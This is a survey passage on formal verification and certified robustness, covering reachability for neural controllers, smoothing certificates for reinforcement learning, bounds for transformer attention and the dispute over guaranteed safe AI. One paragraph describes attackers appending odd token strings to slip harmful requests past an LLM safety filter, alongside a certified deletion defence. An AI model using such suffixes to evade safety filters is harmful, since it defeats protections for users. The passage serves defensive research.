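Frequent control updates make the analysis harder. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so a proof has to cover 500 passes through the network. Only CORA proved anything about it, and only for a starting set with sides 40% of the specified length, which is about 2.6% of the volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high update rate makes the errors build up. They attribute the failures on the docking problem to the safety rule, which sets a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other spacecraft. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so the rule is nonlinear in the state variables.

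The VerticalCAS benchmark tests aircraft collision avoidance in a closed loop. Nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder for ten steps. The pilot may choose among several compliant accelerations. When the pilot always chose the one that brought the aircraft closest to the intruder, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for only one of four initial climb rates and found violations for the other three. When the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, they proved safety for two rates and found violations for the other two. Neither strategy covers every sequence of choices a pilot could make.

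A proof also depends on how the model represents time. immrax models a controller that updates its action continuously. On the single pendulum, it found a violation for this controller, while the other three tools proved the property for one that updates every 0.05 seconds. Both results can be right because they concern different systems.

The four tools proved and refuted essentially the same properties as in 2025. The main change was speed. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14. All the controllers are small, with at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs.

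### Lower bounds on total reward

Nobody has usable equations for an Atari game played from the screen, so Kumar, Levine and Feizi adapted randomized smoothing to whole runs. In their method, policy smoothing, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before choosing an action. An attacker can shift each observation based on everything that has happened so far. The only limit is that the square root of the sum of all squared shifts over the whole run must not exceed ε.

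An adaptive attacker has an enormous number of strategies. As *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* explains, Kumar, Levine and Feizi proved that it is enough to consider an attacker who spends the whole budget on one component of the first observation. If the agent succeeds with probability p when there is noise but no attack, it still succeeds under attack with a probability of at least

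Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ).

For p = 0.95, the guaranteed success rate is 87% at ε = σ/2, 74% at ε = σ and 36% at ε = 2σ. One can bound the expected reward by applying the formula to the probability of exceeding each possible total and combining the results. For instance, an agent that balances a pole for all 200 steps in 95% of noisy runs earns at least 190 on average without an attack. Under attack, its guaranteed average is 148 at ε = σ and 72 at ε = 2σ.

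A budget for the whole run is much stricter than a limit on each reading. If σ is 0.2 and a faulty sensor is off by 0.1 at each of 200 steps, the total is 0.1 · √200, or about 1.4, which is seven times σ. The guaranteed success rate is then practically zero. More noise would raise the limit on ε but also make the agent perform worse. Kumar, Levine and Feizi tested policy smoothing on CartPole, Mountain Car and the Atari games Pong and Freeway.

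CROP (Wu et al., 2022) certifies both single steps and whole runs. For a single step, it averages each action's Q-value over Gaussian noise added to the observation. This average can't change abruptly as the observation shifts, so the gap between the two highest averages gives a radius within which the best action stays the same.

To cover a run, CROP can search through the actions an attacker might cause. At each step, it lists the actions that a shift of up to ε could make the agent take, and follows every branch. The certificate is the lowest total reward among the branches. This search needs a simulator that always responds the same way to the same actions. It also becomes slow if such shifts can often change the agent's action, since 20 steps with two possible actions each give about a million branches. Alternatively, CROP can smooth the whole run and estimate a bound from sampled episodes,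 as policy smoothing does. Wu and colleagues' experiments included Pong, Freeway and CartPole.

### Certificates for a cautious objective

An average can hide occasional disasters. The 2026 paper on risk-sensitive certificates therefore bounds a different quantity,

(1/β) · log E[exp(β · total reward)],

with β below 0. For small β, this is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so unpredictable rewards lower it. An agent that earns 1 in 90% of runs and 0 in the rest has a mean of 0.9, but this measure gives 0.87 at β = −0.6.

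The certificate covers every change to the probabilities of different runs, up to a limit that depends on ε/σ. No real attacker could cause some of these changes, but including them makes the search for the worst case a convex problem with only two unknowns. The program solves that problem on a small sample of episodes, then estimates the bound on a larger sample and subtracts a margin for sampling error, so that the result holds with 99% confidence. The margin is 5.1% of the range of the averaged quantity with 1,000 episodes and 1.6% with 10,000.

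The derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. Kumar, Levine and Feizi's theorem gives some support for this assumption when the budget uses the ℓ2 norm, but the paper does not prove it for the new objective.

The experiments covered Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine that wears out and needs repair, with σ set to 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. The paper presents the certified bounds only as curves. It doesn't attack the agents, so it's unclear how close the bounds are to the real worst case. For Lunar Lander, the curves extend to ε = 1, but the paper's formula suggests that the ℓ1 certificate gives little information well before that. At ε = 0.1, the certificate already allows for an attack that shifts 68% of the probability to the worst possible runs, and at ε = 0.2 the share is 95%.

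The repair problem helps explain why moderate risk aversion raised the certified bounds. A repair costs 2, while a breakdown costs 5. A cautious agent starts repairing at a lower level of wear, so a wrong reading of a badly worn machine is less likely to change the agent's decision. An agent that is too cautious spends too much on repairs that could have waited.

### A model of the system or many episodes

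CAROL, which Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri introduced in 2023 in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, combines elements of both approaches. The agent learns a model of its environment from experience, then passes sets of states through the policy and this model to compute a lower bound on the total reward. Training raises both this bound and the ordinary reward. On four simulated robot tasks, the researchers report that CAROL had much higher certified rewards than two earlier robust training methods and similar rewards under actual attacks. The certificate holds in the real environment only if the learned model's error stays within an assumed limit, and sampled data can show this only with some probability.

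Reachability analysis also depends on its model, but engineers can often derive one from physics and add limits for what it leaves out. The analysis covers every run from the starting set, allows for the full sensor error at every step, and can prove claims about positions, such as that a cart never reaches a wall. However, it has so far worked mainly for small controllers with few inputs.

Smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it works even when the input is an image. But it needs many episodes. Even with no attacker, showing with 99% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 runs fail takes about 46,000 runs without a failure. Crashing a real robot thousands of times is impractical, so in practice the episodes come from a simulator, and the guarantee applies to the real system only as far as the simulator matches it.

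## Why certificates do not yet cover large models

Nobody has yet produced a useful certificate for a whole large language model. Size is one reason, but more computing power would not be enough. These models also use attention, an operation that is harder to bound than a ReLU layer. And for most of what people want from a chatbot, such as harmless answers, nobody has written down a mathematical claim that a verifier could check.

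### Size and depth

Large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words in text and square patches in images. It represents each token as a vector of numbers, and each layer updates these vectors using information from the other tokens.

The 2025 verification competition had a benchmark with two image-classifying transformers of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, according to Kaulen and colleagues. One has two layers and cuts each CIFAR-10 image into four patches, while the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. They classify only 60% and 62% of the test images correctly. For each task, the tools had 100 seconds to determine whether the predicted class stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255, or one brightness level. Of the seven ranked tools, only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered this benchmark.

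The benchmark's designers deliberately made the networks small. They also replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation is nonlinear because it divides each token's vector by the standard deviation of its own entries. After training, batch normalisation only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers, so a verifier can handle it exactly.

Mistral Large 4, a language model from October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, roughly 14 million times as many as the larger of these two networks. A large parameter count does not always make a network hard to certify, as the VGG-16 tasks with a single changing pixel showed. In the same competition, three tools settled all 21 tasks on image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some containing transformers, but only five inputs vary in those tasks. In a text, each token the attacker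 may change adds hundreds or thousands of uncertain numbers.

A company that can run a trillion-parameter model could also compute interval bounds for it, but the bounds would be far too wide to prove anything. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) computed interval bounds for single attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The upper bound typically exceeded the true maximum by 6 to 19 times the full range over which the output could vary. GPT-2 small has 144 heads in 12 layers, and relaxation errors can grow exponentially with depth.

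Backward substitution gives tighter bounds but needs much more memory. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, and each of its layers has 3,072 hidden neurons per token, or about 3 million for a text of 1,000 tokens. Each neuron needs a row of coefficients, with one entry for each of the 768 numbers in every token's vector. For one layer, the table for either the lower or the upper bounds has about 2.4 trillion entries and takes up more than 9 terabytes.

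Processing the table in batches or spreading it over many graphics processors solves the memory problem but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. As in smaller networks, the work also grows with the square of the number of layers. The 144 heads compute about 72 million attention scores for a text of this length, and each score is a sum of 64 products that the verifier has to relax.

Training the model to be easy to certify would tighten the bounds, but even on small image classifiers this costs a lot of accuracy.

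### How verifiers bound attention

An attention head computes three vectors from each token, called its query, key and value. To update one token, the head multiplies that token's query with the key of every token it may read, which gives a score sj for each. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights,

aj = exp(sj) / (exp(s1) + … + exp(sn)),

which are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the average of the values with these weights. An uncertain input therefore enters two multiplications, first of queries with keys and then of weights with values.

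Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the first verifier for transformers in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, by extending CROWN's linear bounds to products. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, then (1 + x)(1 − y) can't be negative, and multiplying this out gives

xy ≤ 1 + x − y.

Swapping x and y gives a second upper bound, 1 − x + y. At x = y = 0 the product is 0 but both bounds equal 1, whereas the triangle around a ReLU on the same range is off by at most ½. The researchers also broke the softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, and bounded each step separately.

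DeepT, from *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021), writes each number as a constant plus multiples of noise terms between −1 and 1. Numbers that depend on the same input share noise terms, so x − x comes out as 0. Multiplying numbers that share a noise term produces its square, which DeepT has to relax. For instance, (2 + e)(3 + e) equals 6 + 5e + e². Since e² lies between 0 and 1, DeepT can replace it with ½ + ½f, where f is a new noise term. The paper reports certified radii 28 times as large, on average, as those of the best earlier method.

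Later work bounds the softmax in one step. Suppose an attention head averages three tokens with fixed values 3, 2 and 0, and each score can be anywhere between −1 and 1. The first two weights can each reach 0.79, but not at the same time. Interval arithmetic treats the weights separately, so it gives an upper bound of 3.93 on the output, even though a weighted average of 3, 2 and 0 can't exceed 3.

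*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) finds the exact maximum instead. Raising a token's score increases the output if the token's value is above the current output and lowers it if the value is below. So at the maximum, the tokens with the highest values have their highest possible scores, and the rest have their lowest. After sorting the tokens by value, the method only has to try each point where the two groups could divide, which gives at most n + 1 candidates for n tokens. In the example, raising only the first score gives 2.57, raising the first two gives 2.34, and raising none or all gives 1.67, so the exact bound is 2.57.

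Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that no valid bound computed only from the score ranges can be tighter than theirs. In tests on small attention models for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, they report that their verifier matched or beat α-CROWN and branch and bound in much less time.

But a token's score and value usually depend on the same input. Let the first token have score x1 and value −x1, with x1 between −1 and 1 as in the example network, and let the second token have score 0 and value 0. The output is then the first token's weight times its value. The weight can reach 0.73 and the value can reach 1, so the best upper bound from the separate ranges is 0.73. These maxima occur at different inputs, though, x1 = 1 for the weight and x1 = −1 for the value, and the true maximum of the output is 0.27. The triangle relaxation also gave a loose bound because it combined neuron values from different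 inputs.

### What Ataei proves about single heads

Ataei shows that the worst case for a single attention head can be computed exactly when the query is fixed. Let sj be the attention score of token j and hj its value along the direction of interest. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when the sum of exp(sj)(hj − λ) over all tokens is positive. With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so one can maximise the terms separately and add the results.

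In the last example, the second token contributes −λ. The first contributes exp(x1)(−x1 − λ), which is largest at x1 = −1 for any λ between 0 and 1. For λ = 0.5, the highest possible sum is −0.32, which proves that the output never reaches 0.5. For λ = 0.2, the highest sum is 0.09, so some input gives an output above 0.2. Repeating this with values of λ in between leads to the exact maximum of 0.27. For a GPT-2 head reading a short text, this method typically took 0.13 seconds.

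If the query can vary too, the terms no longer separate, because every score contains the same uncertain query. Ataei proves that the problem is then NP-hard for boxes, even with two tokens and fixed values. The proof encodes the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The corners of the two tokens' boxes represent the possible divisions, and the score between the tokens measures the cut.

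Approximating the maximum can also be hard. If the score can vary by an amount between 1.12 and 2, then unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always bound the maximum to within 1/200 of the output's range. The difficulty comes from multiplying an uncertain query by an uncertain key, not from the softmax, since Rezazadeh and Davoodi's problem includes a softmax and is easy.

In a deep model, fixing a word guarantees a fixed query only in the first layer. That layer mixes information from earlier tokens into the word's vector, so if those tokens can vary, the word's query in the second layer can vary too. The exact method therefore applies directly to the first layer, but a proof for the whole model would need to handle the harder case where the query also varies.

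For that case, Ataei uses a relaxation similar to the semidefinite one for ReLU networks. Its matrix includes the products of the attention weights and the changes in the tokens, so it links the weights to the values, which the separate ranges did not. The relaxation represents the lower side of the exponential exactly and bounds the upper side with a straight line. Ataei proves that for small changes, the error shrinks with the square of the radius, so halving the radius divides the error by four. The change in the output only halves, so the bound becomes nearly exact at small radii.

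The experiments covered all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five short prompts. Each head received five tokens, and each token's vector could change by a stated percentage of its length. The table shows the median amount by which each method's bound exceeded the worst case, as a percentage of the range over which the output could move.

| Query | Radius | Intervals | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ataei's certificate |
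|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | 0.2% | 570% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| fixed | 2% | 1,680% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% |
| varying | 0.1% | 720% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| varying | 1% | 1,920% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

Ataei's bound was tighter than CROWN's and α-CROWN's in all 5,760 cases, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. The errors of those two methods also shrank roughly with the square of the radius, but they were larger. Running α-CROWN's search for up to 500 steps hardly tightened its bound.

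Bound propagation can give loose bounds because it relaxes one operation at a time. For example, the maximum of x1² + x2² on the disc of radius 1 is 1. Each square can reach 1, so bounding them separately gives 2, even though they can't both reach 1 at the same point. With 100 inputs, the separate bound would be 100 and the true maximum would still be 1. Changing the slopes of the lines used in the relaxation can't fix this.

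The same thing happens in layer normalisation, which computes the variance of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. If these numbers can vary within a small ball, bounding each square separately overestimates the variance's quadratic part by a factor of 767. For whole GPT-2 layers, Ataei calculated that bounding the operations separately should overestimate the quadratic part of the output's change by a median factor of 140. CROWN's actual bounds were somewhat looser than that.

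The improvement takes longer to compute. With a varying query, Ataei's method took a median of 22 seconds per case, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for CROWN and less than a second for α-CROWN. When a head read 13 tokens instead of five, the time rose to more than six minutes, and real prompts often contain thousands of tokens.

These certificates cover single attention heads, not the whole of GPT-2. They assume that a head's input vectors stay within a small ball, but in the full model those vectors come from earlier layers, where the changes may already have grown. A proof about the next word would have to track the uncertainty through all 12 layers, including their normalisation and hidden neurons. Ataei names this as the first direction for further work. The balls are also small compared with realistic changes to the text, since swapping a word for a synonym usually moves its vector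 much further than 1%. Even at a radius of 1%, 94% of the cases Ataei tested fell into a range where every method had given loose bounds on artificial heads.

### Harmless answers and paraphrases

Even if someone solved all these problems and could compute tight bounds for any transformer, they would still need to define a set of inputs and a limit on the outputs to certify a chatbot.

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A claim such as "the score for *yes* is higher than the score for *no*" is as easy to state as a classifier's specification, but it is much harder to define a harmless answer. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and no known formula separates the harmless ones from the rest. Whether an answer is harmless may also depend on facts outside the text, because a dose of medicine that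 is right for an adult can kill a child.

One could train a second network to classify answers as safe or dangerous, and prove that it classifies everything the chatbot produces as safe. If the second network misclassifies some dangerous answers, the chatbot could give them without violating the certificate, because the proof covers only the second network's classifications.

Certification is also difficult because a model adds each chosen token to its input before choosing the next, so it works in a closed loop, like the controllers in the previous section. A tiny change in one score can alter which token is chosen, and every later token may then change too.

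The set of inputs is no easier to define. Ideally, a certificate would cover every way of phrasing the same request, but paraphrases don't form an ε-ball. Compare these three sentences:

- The drug is safe for children.
- The drug is not safe for children.
- Kids can take this medicine.

The first two sentences differ by one word but have opposite meanings. The third means roughly the same as the first but shares almost no words with it. A ball around the first sentence large enough to include the third would probably include the second as well. Most other points in the ball would not correspond to any text.

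The competition's safeNLP benchmark is one attempt to get around this. It uses sentences from two collections, one of questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and one of medical questions. Variants of each sentence are made by changing letters and words and by having a language model paraphrase it. Another language model, Sentence-BERT, turns every variant into a list of numbers, which the benchmark represents with 30 inputs. The verifier receives the smallest box containing all the variants and must prove that a classifier with 128 hidden neurons gives every point in the box the same label.

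According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 tasks, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. A proof covers the variants the designers generated, but someone else's paraphrase may lie outside the box. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not match any real sentence. The tools verify only the small classifier. If Sentence-BERT gives a dangerous request nearly the same numbers as a harmless one, no proof about the classifier will reveal it. The designers suggest using verified classifiers like these as filters in front of larger systems.

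### Guarantees that are possible now

Word substitutions are easier to specify, because one can list the allowed replacements for each word. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) put a box around the vectors of each word's replacements and trained small text classifiers with interval bounds. These models classified 75% of film reviews correctly under attack, compared with 8% for ordinary models. DeepT later certified transformers against synonym swaps at any position in a text. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) points out that certifying a ball rules out every synonym attack that stays inside it.

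For a single attention head, Ataei can compute the exact worst case over listed word substitutions, even when the query word can change. With 20 words and five options for each, there are about 95 trillion possible texts. Once the query word is chosen, the other words contribute separate terms, so about 500 scores are enough to find the worst case. In a full model, later layers mix the words together, so this shortcut no longer works.

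Randomized smoothing applies to far larger models. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised its certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 71% at a radius of 0.5. They used an image-generating model to remove the noise that smoothing adds before an ordinary classifier labelled the images for the majority vote.

For text, Zeng and colleagues (2023) replaced the Gaussian noise with random masking. Suppose a text has 100 words and each vote is based on ten of them, chosen at random. If an attacker changes five words, about 58% of the votes use none of the changed words, so the attack can affect at most 42%. A class that wins more than 92% of the votes on the original text is therefore certain to win on the altered one. The drawback is that the model has to classify the text from a tenth of its words.

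*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses deletion to protect a safety filter. Attackers can sometimes get a harmful request past a filter by adding a string of odd-looking tokens at the end. The method checks the full prompt, then repeatedly deletes the last token and checks again, up to a set number of deletions. It rejects the prompt if any version looks harmful. If the added string has no more tokens than the maximum number of deletions, one version is the original request, so the attack fails if the filter recognises that request as harmful. The guarantee doesn't cover rewording, and the extra checks make the method more likely to reject a harmless prompt by mistake.

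Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, object that smoothing needs many runs per prompt, is mostly limited to classification, and can't be more accurate than the model is on disturbed inputs. They propose a statistical guarantee against random changes, such as typing errors or different formatting. They tested their approach on three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using only classification tasks in which the first word of the answer decides the label.

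One of their guarantees covers any internal quantity of the model, such as the score of a possible answer. Let C be a limit on how far random changes shift this quantity on average, and let V be a limit on its variance. With probability at least 1 − φ, the quantity then moves by less than

C + √(V·m/φ)

on all m prompts in a given set. If the standard deviation is 0.1, C is 0 and φ is 5%, this comes to 0.45 for one prompt and 6.3 for 200 prompts together. For a model of this size, nobody can calculate C and V exactly, so in practice they have to come from samples.

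A second version uses a limit γ on how steeply the quantity can change. It assumes that each of n numbers changes independently by at most c, and bounds the movement by

C + c·γ·√(2n·ln(2m/φ)).

If γ refers to straight-line distance, however, the statistical limit is no improvement on a worst-case bound. The n changes together move the input by at most c·√n, so the quantity can move by at most c·γ·√n, which is always less than the statistical limit.

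Zhou and colleagues' main practical idea follows from the term C. If random changes tend to push an answer's score in one direction, subtracting a constant from the score can cancel part of the shift without retraining the whole model. They acknowledge that this doesn't always help. The guarantee covers only random changes, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for the worst prompt.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, claim more broadly that larger models can provably tolerate larger shifts in the tasks they face. They study how a model learns a new task from examples in its prompt, and prove that the tolerable shift grows with the square root of m, the dimension of the attention heads. The proof covers a single layer of attention, without the softmax or any hidden neurons, solving linear regression. In simulations with m from 4 to 1,024, the measured exponent was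 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5. The researchers describe their evidence from 21 real language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, as qualitative.

Even if the theorem held for real models, it might not support the title's claim, because developers usually make models larger by adding layers and heads while keeping the dimension of each head at around 64 or 128.

Another approach is to find out how a network works and use that to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million inputs, so a computer can prove the network's accuracy by trying them all. They found that the network mostly attends to the largest number and copies it. A proof can then bound how much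 more the network attends to a larger number than to a smaller one and how reliably it copies, which takes far fewer calculations than running every input.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs tended to give weaker bounds, but a more accurate understanding of how the networks worked made the bounds tighter. The main obstacle was that the weights contained many small irregularities that no explanation covered, and the proofs had to assume that these all added up in the worst way. A language model has many more layers in which such errors could accumulate, and researchers understand only parts of how it works. These proofs also bound average accuracy over all inputs, so a network can meet the bound and still fail on some inputs.

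### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think formal proofs should play a central part in AI safety anyway. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone can't justify using very capable AI systems where failures would be catastrophic. They propose combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. The verifier could also prove a limit on the probability of harm. The cart in the previous section had all three parts on a small scale: its equations of motion, a wall it must not hit, and Reach-LP to check that it doesn't.

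Such a proof could cover what a large model produces instead of the model's trillion parameters. The large model could design a small controller or write a program, and the verifier would check only the result. The large model could even write the proof for a separate program to check. This avoids the obstacles of size and attention, but someone still has to supply the specification and the model of the world.

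Andrew Dickson criticized this part of the plan in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is about symbols, so it can at best guarantee the behaviour of an approximation of the physical world, and usually only for a short time. Engineers can accept this limit for a simple machine, but the threats that worry people most involve systems such as the human body, which nobody has modelled in enough detail to prove that a new molecule or DNA sequence is harmless.

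Dickson adds that even a perfect model would need accurate data about its starting conditions, which more intelligence can't supply without measurements. Since people can alter a physical device after certification, a guarantee would require repeated inspections.

In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang and colleagues report that they had the key steps of their argument checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The check makes a mistake in those steps unlikely, but it doesn't show that a real language model behaves like one layer of linear attention.

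Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She stresses that the approach's supporters don't promise absolute certainty about the real world or plan to verify the inner workings of a giant network. A world model can also be useful without being detailed, as long as it accounts for what it leaves out. The cart's model, for example, could allow for any wind up to a certain strength instead of predicting the weather.

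The two sides agree that a proof is only as reliable as the model it is based on, and disagree mainly about how many important dangers can be modelled well enough. The answer probably varies by case. Software is a good candidate, because a claim such as "this program never reads another user's files" can have an exact meaning and the program's behaviour follows known rules. Power grids and aircraft are harder to model, but engineers already trust equations for them, with limits on the error. Dickson's objection is strongest for a general-purpose chatbot, whose effects depend on what millions of people do with its answers. Guaranteed safe AI could still restrict what such a system controls, for instance by requiring a verifier to approve any change it makes to a power station's settings, but its conversations would remain uncertified.
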